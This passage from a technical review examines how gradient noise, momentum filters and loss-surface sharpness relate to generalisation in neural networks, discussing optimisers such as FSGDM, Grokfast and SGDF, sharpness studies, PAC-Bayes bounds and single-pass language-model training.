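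Li and colleagues conclude from these results that fast components harm the network late in training, that keeping the original gradient early helps, and that gradually amplifying slow components also helps. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion about late training but notes that the training of highly non-linear networks is hard to describe in terms of frequency filters.

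### Fixed filters and the effective learning rate

The runs with fixed u are the simplest to interpret. Sorting them by starting effective learning rate, which is 0.1 times the gain for a constant gradient, gives this order:

| Effective learning rate | Filter | Gain, sign-flipping gradient | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | High-pass, u = 0.9 | 1 | 53.4% |
| 0.025 | High-pass, u = 0.6 | 1 | 65.1% |
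| 0.053 | Amplifying high-pass, u = 0.9 | 10 | 73.8% |
| 0.054 | High-pass, u = 0.3 | 1 | 72.5% |
| 0.063 | Amplifying high-pass, u = 0.6 | 2.5 | 74.6% |
| 0.077 | Amplifying high-pass, u = 0.3 | 1.4 | 75.7% |
| 0.1 | Low-pass, u = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.54, 0.25 and 0.053 | 77.0%, 76.8% and 76.8% |
| 0.14 | Amplifying low-pass, u = 0.3 | 0.77 | 78.0% |
| 0.25 | Amplifying low-pass, u = 0.6 | 0.63 | 79.5% |
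| 1.0 | Amplifying low-pass, u = 0.9 | 0.53 | 79.7% |

Accuracy almost always rises with the effective learning rate, whichever filter is used. The three low-pass filters have the same effective learning rate, and their accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points even though their gains for the fastest-changing gradient components differ tenfold. The results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 follow nearly the same order. A filter that stays the same throughout training therefore seems to affect accuracy mainly through its effective learning rate. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that momentum has no advantage at small batch sizes once the effective learning rates match.

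The learning rate was probably also too low for the averaged filters. When Li and colleagues varied the batch size, the averaged form of momentum reached 79.42% at batch size 64, 76.84% at 128 and 69.03% at 256, while ordinary momentum stayed between 78.96% and 79.71%. At a fixed number of epochs, halving the batch size doubles both the number of steps and the temperature, so the averaged form probably needed larger steps. The gap of almost three points between the two forms at batch size 128 is weak evidence for amplifying slow components, because a higher learning rate might have closed it.

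### Evidence for an early benefit

The cleanest test of early fast components compares low-pass filters in the averaged form, since they all have the same effective learning rate. With μ = 1,000, u starts at zero and passes 0.9 in epoch 23 and 0.99 in epoch 253, so the run keeps the fast components at first. It reached 77.12%, compared with 76.84% for a fixed u of 0.9 and 76.98% for a fixed u of 0.3. The gain is 0.1 to 0.3 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.1 points, and 77.12% is the best result from three values of μ. Part of the gain could also come from late training, because the schedule filters more strongly than u = 0.9 for the last 277 epochs.

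Very strong filtering has a larger effect. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues fixed u at 0.99, and the averaged form reached only 73.09% accuracy. The falling schedule with ν = 100, which sets u to 0.99 in the first epoch and 0.20 in the second, reached 72.58%. Strong filtering in the first epoch alone was therefore about as harmful as strong filtering throughout, while strong filtering late in the rising schedule did no harm. This is good evidence that the first of 300 epochs can have a lasting effect.

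The loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence that the network needed the fast components in that epoch. At u = 0.99 the gradients in the average have a mean age of 99 steps, and the right direction may change quickly at the start of training. The filter also raises the highest stable curvature from 20 to about 4,000 during the first epoch, and this limit falls to about 30 in the second. The network could enter a sharp region and become unstable when the limit drops. Either stale gradients or the changing stability limit could explain the loss of accuracy, and Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

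They rely instead on a comparison with the high-pass filter under the same falling schedule. It reached 76.82%, four points more than the low-pass filter, which they take to suggest that fast components are crucial early on. But at u = 0.99 the high-pass filter passes only 0.5% of a persistent gradient, so the effective learning rate in the first epoch is 0.0005. By the third epoch u has fallen to 0.11 and the filter is close to plain SGD. The run therefore resembles plain SGD with very little learning in the first epoch, and its accuracy matches that of the fixed low-pass filters. A network that skipped the first epoch might have done equally well. The comparison shows that the low-pass filter reduced accuracy, but not that the fast components improved it.

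The same high-pass run also weakens the claim that fast components are harmful late in training, because it left them almost unchanged for the last 290 epochs and finished only 0.3 points behind the best low-pass run.

Li and colleagues also plotted test accuracy over the first ten epochs, with μ and ν both set to 10,000. Networks that started with an unfiltered gradient learned quickly, as did the network with a fixed low-pass filter at u = 0.9, which removes about 95% of the fastest component. The network with a high-pass filter and falling u, which keeps the fast components and weakens the slow ones, was among the networks that learned slowly. These curves suggest that a network needs the slow components of the gradient early in training, not the fast ones. However, they mostly measure learning speed, since ten epochs are too few to show how well the finished network generalises.

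The final comparison switched filter types during training. Going from high-pass to low-pass gave 77.00%, and the reverse order gave 74.77%. With amplifying filters, the same two orders gave 78.91% and 72.60%. This fits the claim that fast components are more useful early than late, but the effective learning rate also changed. The largest gain of the amplifying filters was about 31, so a run that began by amplifying slow components at that strength would have started at an effective learning rate of about 3, three times that of ordinary momentum.

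### The optimiser built on these findings

Li and colleagues combined their conclusions in an optimiser called FSGDM (Frequency Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum). It uses the amplifying low-pass filter with v = 1 and a rising u, and sets μ to 0.033 times the total number of steps. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 reached 81.44% accuracy, against 79.71% with ordinary momentum. FSGDM was ahead by 0.1 to 1.7 points in seven image classification tests, and did better in translation and simulated robot control.

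The gain of FSGDM for a persistent gradient is 1/(1 − u) = 1 + t/μ, which grows in a straight line from 1 to about 31. Multiplying it by the decaying learning rate gives the effective learning rate over the course of training:

| Share of training completed | Ordinary momentum | FSGDM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

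FSGDM in effect raises the learning rate gradually, keeps it high in the middle of training and lowers it later than usual. At the start, it passes about twice as much of the fastest component as ordinary momentum does, but its effective learning rate is ten times lower, and so is its temperature at the same batch size. Measured by temperature, FSGDM therefore has less early noise. Its success does not support the view that strong early noise helps, although passing more of the fast components early is also called early noise.

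Two sets of experiments on the design of FSGDM also point to the learning rate. In one, the best settings had values of v between 0.5 and 3, so the strength of the fast components at the start varied sixfold. Accuracy stayed between 80.98% and 81.70% with no clear trend. What these settings shared was a final gain of about 31 for persistent gradients. In the other experiment, Li and colleagues replaced their schedule with others that also started near zero and ended near the same value of u. All of them kept the fast components early, yet they did worse:

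| Schedule for u | Gain for a persistent gradient, halfway through training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.9 | 78.24% |
| Sine | 2.6 | 78.76% |
| Exponential | 9.3 | 80.38% |
| FSGDM | 16 | 81.44% |

Accuracy again follows the effective learning rate, this time in the middle of training. (A fourth alternative, logarithmic, gave 78.70%, but its published formula yields negative values of u for more than half the run.)

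Tuning also favoured FSGDM. Li and colleagues chose its settings by the test error of three networks, including the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but used default settings for ordinary momentum. They would need to tune ordinary momentum's learning rate and schedule just as carefully to show that the filter itself helps.

### What a cleaner test would measure

Nobody in this line of work measured how much of the gradient changes quickly. Li and colleagues plotted the overall length of the gradient and of the momentum sum, but not the gradient's strength at each frequency. They also did not separate sampling noise, which is roughly equally strong at all frequencies, from bouncing across steep valleys, which is strongest at high frequencies. *DOME* (2025) describes some fast changes as oscillations along the sharpest directions of the loss. It also warns that the frequencies momentum suppresses depend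 on u and need not match those oscillations, so momentum could also remove useful fast changes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, describe a probe that would help separate the sources of fast variation in the gradient. They stopped training a small language model at step 3,000 of 5,100, kept the weights fixed and computed gradients for hundreds of different batches. The full gradient cannot change while the weights are fixed, so all the variation comes from sampling. Comparing it with the variation in gradients recorded while the weights move would show how much of the fast-changing component comes from that movement.

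A direct experiment could split the minibatch gradient at each step into the full-batch gradient and the noise, and filter them separately. One group of networks would receive the full-batch gradient plus smoothed noise, and another would receive the smoothed full-batch gradient plus unfiltered noise. Each group would use its own best learning rate. Some runs would apply the filter only in the first few epochs, and others only in the last few. If fast-changing noise helps early on, smoothing the noise early should lower test accuracy even when the training loss is the same, and smoothing it late should not. If smoothing the full-batch gradient lowers test accuracy instead, the cause is more likely to be oscillation or the delay that a filter introduces.

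Computing the full gradient on CIFAR-10 takes about 390 times as much computation as a batch of 128, but the experiment needs it only for short phases. The filter must also preserve the slow-changing part of the noise, or it will change the temperature as well. Orvieto and colleagues' results with anticorrelated noise do not settle the question, because they injected the noise artificially and it also worked late in training.

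### Amplifying slow components

Another line of work attributes generalisation to the slow part of the gradient. It concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples quickly but does well on new ones only much later. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, proposed that fast changes in the gradient cause the early memorisation and slow changes cause the late generalisation. Their method adds an amplified average of recent gradients to the current one:

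ĝₜ = gₜ + λ × (average of the last w gradients).

With λ = 5 and w = 100, the filter makes a constant gradient six times as large and leaves one that flips sign every step unchanged.

They tested it on a small transformer that learned multiplication modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the product by 97. The table shows how many training steps the network took to reach 95% accuracy on new examples.

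| Gradient used for the update | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original gradient throughout | 39,890 |
| Slow part amplified throughout | 2,940 |
| Slow part amplified only after step 500 | 1,920 |
| Original gradient until step 500, then only the slow part | Did not converge |

Adding a penalty on large weights increased the speed-up from 14-fold to about 50-fold. A version that saves memory by keeping a running average instead of past gradients also shortened the delay 22-fold in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and raised its final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%.

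These results partly agree with Li and colleagues on timing, since the network did best with an unfiltered gradient early on and amplified slow components later. They disagree about the fast components late in training, which the network still needed after step 500 even though it had already fitted its training data. Using only the average from the start also made training slower and less stable. Lee and colleagues began with the idea that the fast part leads to overfitting, but conclude that both parts are necessary.

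It is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary training. Researchers induce grokking deliberately by using small datasets or unusually large starting weights, and the method mainly shortens a delay that most networks do not have. Lee and colleagues also amplified the slow-changing part of the whole gradient, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the full-batch gradient from that of sampling noise.

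Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the speed-up to differences in strength between gradient directions, rather than to how the gradient changes over time. They treat a layer's gradient as a matrix and split it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Ordinary gradient descent moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. In their simplest model, the weak direction has variance ε, and the delay before the network generalises grows as 1/ε when the starting weights are large. Their method gives all the directions equal strength at each step. Networks trained this way learned modular addition and multiplication after a few epochs, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent stayed on a long plateau.

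They describe their method as a simplified version of Grokfast that weakens "high-frequency" directions, meaning those with large singular values. Singular values can be computed from a single gradient, so they don't measure how fast the gradient changes over training steps. A direction with a large singular value could stay steady while a weaker one flips sign at every step. If equalising the directions is enough to remove the delay, Grokfast may work because it speeds up progress in neglected directions, and whether changes are fast or slow may matter less.

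### Other explanations of why momentum helps

Momentum might also help by giving a better estimate of the full gradient. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of this estimate into bias and variance. Averaging over more steps reduces the variance because the noise partly cancels, but it increases the bias because the average includes gradients computed at earlier weights. If the noise and the curvature change during training, no fixed u can suit all of it.

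Their optimiser, SGDF, mixes the running average m with the current gradient g at every step:

ĝ = m + √K (g − m), where K = s / (s + (g − m)²).

Here s is an estimate of the variance of the running average. If s is 1 and the current gradient differs from the average by 3, K is 0.1 and the estimate moves about a third of the way towards the current gradient. If the difference is 0.5, K is 0.8 and the estimate moves about 90% of the way. The filter smooths strongly when a gradient looks like an outlier and lightly otherwise, without a schedule that treats early and late training differently.

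SGDF did better than SGD on most of the image tasks. For example, a ResNet-50 reached 76.72% on ImageNet with SGDF and 76.13% with SGD, although the SGD figure came from publicly released networks, not new runs. Yao and colleagues also measured sharpness in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The trace of the Hessian was 192 with SGDF and between 284 and 492 with three forms of SGD, at similar performance on the training set. A method designed to remove gradient noise therefore reached a flatter solution, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that noisier updates lead to flatter regions. However, the learning rates and filters also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

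Removing noise also explains the role of momentum in Muon, an optimiser that makes all the directions of a layer's update equally strong. Li, Zhang and colleagues show that equalising a single noisy gradient would make weak directions that are mostly noise as strong as the useful ones, whereas averaging gradients first shrinks the noise and leaves the persistent directions standing out. Assuming, among other things, that the signal lies in fixed directions, they prove a bound on the strongest remaining noise direction that shrinks as (2T − 1)^(−1/4), where u is the momentum coefficient and T = 1/(1 − u) is roughly the number of steps in the average. Raising u from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the bound by about 45%. In their training runs, averaging before equalising gave a lower validation loss than equalising first or not averaging. They did not vary the amount of averaging between early and late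 training, so their results support smoothing in general but do not address whether fast-changing components help at the start.

Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, tested momentum without any sampling noise. They trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, without data augmentation or batch normalisation, using batch sizes from small to the full training set. For each method, they tuned the step size and momentum for the best test accuracy and averaged the results over five seeds. Momentum improved test accuracy most with full batches, and the advantage vanished at very small batch sizes. With augmentation and batch normalisation, momentum helped only slightly, and only at large batch sizes.

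Jelassi and Li attribute this to the earlier gradients that momentum retains. In their model, all examples of a class share a feature, which is strong in most examples and weak in a few. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, first learns the feature from the strong examples. Those examples then contribute almost no gradient, so plain gradient descent fits the weak examples by memorising their irrelevant details. Momentum still carries the earlier gradients, which point along the shared feature, so it keeps strengthening that feature until the network uses it to classify the weak examples correctly. They proved this for a network with one hidden layer.

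To test the idea on real images, they shuffled the colour channels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, which makes the usual features harder to recognise. Full-batch training with momentum reached 79.47% accuracy overall and 53.30% on the altered images, compared with 68.33% and 34.80% without momentum. The benefit also depends on the data, as momentum made almost no difference to test accuracy when the inputs were random Gaussian numbers.

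Jelassi and Li's explanation relies on a slow component that persists from early in training, which conflicts with the idea that the fast part of the early gradient helps. The learning rate could again account for some of the result. A full-batch run of 300 epochs has only 300 steps. At a given curvature, momentum with u = 0.9 allows an effective learning rate 19 times as high as plain gradient descent before training becomes unstable, and searching over step sizes cannot remove that advantage. Leclerc and Madry had earlier reported that a larger learning rate without momentum could give the same benefit, but Jelassi and Li suspect that data augmentation and batch normalisation account for that finding.

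## Observations linking flatness to generalisation

Smaller batches lead to flatter solutions in many image networks, but this can explain better test performance only if flatter solutions also do better on new data. Researchers have tested this by comparing the sharpness of many trained networks with how well they generalise. The results depend on how they measure sharpness and which networks they compare.

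### Measures of sharpness and their cost

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers almost never compute it in full. They instead multiply it by chosen vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

| Measure | How to estimate it | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Lanczos iteration, which multiplies the Hessian by a sequence of vectors | About 50 products |
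| Trace | Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over vectors v of random signs | One product per random vector |
| Average rise in loss | Add random noise to the weights and recompute the loss | One loss calculation per draw |
| Highest loss within a set distance | Climb the loss by gradient steps | About 20 gradient steps |
| All eigenvalues | Many separate Lanczos runs | 50,000 products in one test on 12,960 weights |

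Near a minimum, adding random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, and the highest loss within a distance ρ exceeds the minimum by about ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that away from a minimum, the highest nearby loss mostly reflects the slope. This matters for large networks, whose training often stops before they fit all their data.

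### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. In the earlier two-weight example, w₂·relu(w₁x) is the same function for weights of 1 and 1 as for 10 and 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error at x = 1, the Hessian trace at a perfect fit is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

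More generally, at any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is not zero, the same kind of rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not solve the problem, because that region includes all the rescaled copies of the network and so has infinite volume for every minimum.

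The objection proves that raw sharpness cannot determine generalisation, but it is weaker for the networks that training produces. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent could not stay at the second solution, because the curvature there is far above the limit of 20. A penalty on large weights also discourages that solution, since w₁² + w₂² is exactly the trace in this example.

Scale-adjusted measures address this objection by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size, which amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, the adjusted trace is 2w₁²w₂², which equals 2 for both networks.

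With cross-entropy loss, scaling up a network's outputs can flatten the loss without changing any predicted class. For a one-weight, two-class model with output z and predicted probability p, the curvature adjusted for the size of the weight is z²p(1 − p). On a correctly classified example, this curvature falls from 0.17 at z = 5 to 0.0045 at z = 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after dividing the outputs by their spread.

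The other difficulty is that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have more symmetries than rescaling, according to work cited in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026). For example, their attention layers depend on the product of two weight matrices, and one can mix the columns of both without changing the product. Adjusting each weight for its own size does not remove this symmetry.

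### Thousands of small image networks

The strongest evidence for a link comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations of seven settings, each with three possible values. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They aimed to stop every run at a training loss of 0.01, so that differences in training progress would not drive the results. They then compared more than 40 measures with the gap between training and test error.

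The main score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The best sharpness measure was based on the smallest change, relative to the size of each weight, that could raise the training error to 10%. It scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The size of the weights alone scored 0.073.

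Jiang and colleagues also compared networks that differed in only one setting. The last column below shows how well that setting alone predicts the generalisation gap, based on conventional expectations such as "smaller batches generalise better".

| Setting varied | Sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (32 to 128) | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
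| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |

Sharpness predicted the effect of batch size on generalisation less well than batch size itself did. For learning rate and weight decay, sharpness and the setting itself were about equally good predictors. Sharpness might still explain how these settings affect generalisation, but the scores are also consistent with the settings changing sharpness and generalisation separately.

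Jiang and colleagues measured how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap when up to two hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, sharpness removed about 5% of the uncertainty, while random numbers removed less than 0.1%. Sharpness therefore adds some information, but the other five hyperparameters could still be responsible for it.

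They also measured the variance of the gradients at two points in training. At the end of training, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.311, so lower variance tended to go with better generalisation. After one epoch, the correlation was only 0.070. The variance of the gradients at the weights reached is not the same as the amount of noise the network trained with, but this result gives no sign that the first epoch is especially informative.

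Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's accuracy over settings, because a measure that is right 90% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in a tenth still averages 81%. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each by its worst case. None did better than a coin flip on this score, and every measure failed completely under some change of settings. One bad case is enough to fail this test, but a measure that captured the cause of generalisation should pass it, at least within a limited family of networks.

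### Larger networks and reversed correlations

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether scale-adjusted sharpness predicts test error in more modern settings. They mainly measured sharpness as the highest loss near the solution, computed on groups of 256 training examples.

- **Training on ImageNet.** Among 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. After correcting for output scale, sharpness separated networks trained with dropout or a similar method from those without, but this grouping did not match their test errors.
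- **Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet.** Sharpness did not identify the best of 72 networks on ordinary test images. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter networks consistently did worse.
- **Fine-tuning BERT on sentence pairs.** Fifty networks differed only in their random seeds. On some deliberately misleading test sentences their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

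They then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, keeping only those with a training error of at most 1% to exclude networks that had stopped far from a minimum. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error, but across all the ResNets the reported correlations were only 0.30 and −0.36. For the transformers, one version of the measure gave a correlation of −0.68.

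The learning rate explains much of this. Higher rates generally produced flatter networks. For a ResNet trained from scratch, higher rates can also improve test accuracy, so flatness and accuracy rise together. When CLIP is fine-tuned, high rates damage features it learned from a much larger dataset, so flatness rises while accuracy on unusual images falls.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data, even in a very simple model. They studied a linear predictor whose coefficients are each the product of two weights. With a suitable scale adjustment, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The predictor (1, 0) then has a sharpness of 1 on both measures, while (0.6, 0.6) has an average sharpness of 1.2 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.6, so which predictor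 is flatter depends on the measure. Average sharpness is the better guide to generalisation if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better if it uses many.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on transformers has mostly confirmed that classical sharpness is an unreliable predictor of generalisation. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text. They used 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SGD, 25 for SGD with momentum, and 36 combinations of settings for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Classical sharpness did not reliably predict the gap between training and test loss, and with AdamW the correlation was strongly negative, so sharper networks had smaller gaps.

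Their alternative uses all the curvatures. For each direction, it takes the logarithm of the factor by which a training step multiplies small differences between weights. It adds these logarithms from the largest down until the sum turns negative, then interpolates to get a "sharpness dimension". At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, curvatures of 25, 15 and 5 give factors of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and a dimension of about 1.6. Smoothed estimates of this dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimisers. The calculation takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs every curvature, including the many near zero that are hardest to estimate.

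In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with a measure of the network's complexity, such as the size of its weights or outputs. Among pairs in which one network was both flatter and simpler, they counted how often that network had the larger gap between training and test loss. Random guessing would be wrong for 50% of pairs. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the trace of the scale-adjusted Hessian combined with weight size was wrong for 49.5%. When they replaced the trace with the average rise in loss under large random perturbations, with a standard deviation of half each weight's size, the error fell to 3.4%. For a vision transformer trained with AdamW, the same replacement, paired with output size, reduced the error from 40.6% to 9.4%.

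These results are much better than those of earlier studies, but they support a different kind of flatness. Theories of gradient noise concern curvature close to the solution, which was the weaker predictor. Output size may also help partly because confident mistakes raise the test loss without necessarily affecting test accuracy. Even the pairs that worked best elsewhere had errors of about 30% on one network, a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation.

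Some recent results give stronger support to the link between flatness and generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its entropy-based measure correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap than other sharpness measures do, but the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the comparison used the value that gave the highest correlation. In *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), flatter networks made fewer errors on five of six datasets that differed from the training data. Some of those networks were trained with SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat regions, so the correlation could come from SAM's other effects.

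In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) warn that many measures used to predict generalisation are fragile. They tested a measure that combines sharpness with weight size on a ResNet-50 trained on three image datasets of increasing difficulty. The measure was nearly the same for all three, although the test errors differed clearly.

### Theoretical guarantees that use flatness

A family of results known as PAC-Bayes bounds gives the clearest theoretical reason to expect flat solutions to generalise. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to trained weights w. With n training examples, the average test error of the noisy networks exceeds their average training error by at most roughly

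√(‖w‖² / (4σ²n)),

leaving out a small term. A flat solution tolerates a larger σ before its training error rises, so its bound is tighter. With ‖w‖² = 100 and n = 50,000, the expression is 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 2.2 for σ = 0.01. The second figure is useless, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The weight size in the formula is also why flatness alone is not enough.

Another family of results bounds the test loss of every solution whose sharpness is below a given level. According to *Flatness and Generalization*, these bounds are still sensitive to rescaling and become vacuous when the permitted sharpness is too high.

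In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the batch size for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap shrank, but an earlier information-theoretic bound, which included the total variance of the gradients over training, grew. Their new bound depends on whether the solutions from repeated training runs vary mainly along flat directions. For example, if the curvatures along two directions are 10 and 0.1 and the variances of the weights along them are 0.01 and 1, half the sum of curvature times variance is 0.1. Swapping the variances raises this to about 5, although the total curvature and total variance stay the same.

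The new bound follows the actual gap as the batch size changes and is only a few per cent above it. However, it explains the gap only after the fact, because it uses the curvature of the loss on the whole population of data and the results of several training runs.

Other theorems show that flat solutions do not always generalise. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization* constructs two networks with identical traces. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. One network has a neuron for every training example and outputs zero for anything new. The other has a neuron for each combination of the first few inputs and is always right. The traces are equal because, in both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each training example, with the same strength. With d = 10 and 200 training examples, the memorising network needs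 200 neurons and the other as few as four. The memorising network's weights are therefore much larger in total, so weight decay favours the network that generalises.

On modular arithmetic tasks, adding SAM to weight decay let networks generalise in as little as a quarter of the epochs, but with SAM alone they only memorised. SAM needs two gradients per step, so this at most roughly halves the computation. These results conflict with a 2025 study of grokking summarised in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). That study found that steering networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, and its supporters considered flatness potentially necessary. Flatness could speed up generalisation without being necessary or sufficient for it, which would fit most of both sets of results.

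Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flat solutions can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex, and so has no separate valleys. They used a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution.

A flat minimum can generalise worse than a sharper one, as a simple example shows. Suppose each training example uses a random half of 10,000 weights, and its loss is the sum of the squares of the positive weights among them. With ten examples, about ten weights are never used. If one of those is set to 1 and every other weight to −ρ, the training loss is zero throughout a ball of radius ρ, but a new example uses the weight set to 1 half the time and then has a loss of 1. Setting all the weights to zero gives no loss on any example, including new ones,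 but some small changes to the weights immediately raise the training loss.

Schliserman and colleagues also analysed gradient descent that takes its gradient at the worst point within a radius r. It reached flat solutions, but when r exceeds ρ, its test loss after T steps could be as large as order η²(r − ρ)²T. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in the same setting. These are worst-case constructions, so they are weak evidence of how often flat solutions fail in real networks.

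### What a correlation can show

Flatness can correlate with test accuracy without causing it. For example, if doubling the learning rate halved a network's sharpness and independently added one percentage point to its test accuracy, networks trained at rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 might have sharpness values of 40, 20, 10 and 5 and accuracies of 92%, 93%, 94% and 95%. The flatter networks would always be more accurate, but flattening a network at a fixed learning rate would not improve its accuracy. Batch size can create the same pattern by changing the gradient noise. Training time can too, because longer training makes outputs more extreme, which lowers the measured sharpness.

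Holding the settings fixed removes this problem but leaves less variation to study. The BERT networks had identical settings and performed almost equally on the ordinary test set but differently on the misleading sentences. Sharpness did not distinguish the better networks from the worse ones on either set. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the copies shared a learning rate, and flatness was linked to test loss. But the copies had trained with noise for different lengths of time, which could have affected both.

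Changing flatness directly is more informative, although an optimiser designed to find flat solutions can also have other effects. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases in two-layer networks where some of the flattest solutions generalise badly but sharpness-minimising algorithms still generalise well. In other cases, flatness guaranteed generalisation, or some of the flattest solutions generalised badly and the algorithms did too. An improvement from SAM therefore does not prove that flatness caused it.

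A missing or reversed correlation is easier to interpret than a positive one, because it shows that any benefit of flatness is too weak to outweigh the other effects of the training settings. A positive correlation is consistent with flatness improving generalisation but does not establish it. To test the claim for gradient noise, researchers would need networks that differ in batch size but share a learning rate, a number of steps and a final training loss. If small batches improve generalisation through flatness, then flatness should predict test accuracy among networks with the same batch size, and the effect of batch size should mostly disappear among equally flat networks. The batch-size comparison by Jiang and colleagues comes closest, but it did not include this analysis, and its largest batch was only 128.

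## Experiments on single-pass training and language models

Almost all the evidence on generalisation so far comes from networks trained for many passes over the same data. Developers of large language models have usually had enough text to use each passage only once. Gradient noise plays a different role in this single-pass training, also called online learning.

A network that sees its examples repeatedly can lower its training loss by memorising them, and noise might help by making that harder. In single-pass training, memorising a batch doesn't help because the network never sees it again. Each batch comes from the same source as the test data, so the loss on a batch before the network trains on it estimates the test loss. This leaves no gap between training and test performance for noise to reduce. Gradient noise in this setting is the difference between the batch gradient and the average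 gradient over all the data the source could produce.

Noise could still lead to a better solution, since a network's loss has many valleys. If it did, a noisy run would overtake a quieter one trained for the same number of steps.

### The same networks trained both ways

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, looked for this overtaking by training three networks in both regimes.

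| Network | Single-pass data | Repeated-pass data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image network | ImageNet for 10 epochs, with augmentation | 128,000 ImageNet images |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

The ImageNet runs only approximate a single pass. Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps and averaged at least four runs per setting.

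With repeated passes over the data, large batches performed better at first, but their test performance then levelled off and small batches overtook them. In single-pass training, the runs with larger batches had lower loss at every step.

The repeated-pass result is weaker evidence for an effect of noise than the single-pass result. In the same number of steps, a batch eight times larger goes through a fixed training set eight times as often, so the network begins to memorise after fewer steps. Single-pass training avoids this problem because it never repeats an example. Larger batches still bring in more data, but they are the only way to reduce the noise here.

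Vyas and colleagues also found that a small penalty on large weights lowered the test loss of a network trained on CIFAR-5m in a single pass. They used this result to answer the objection that gradient noise failed to help only because a network that cannot overfit has no use for regularisation.

### Switching the noise during a single pass

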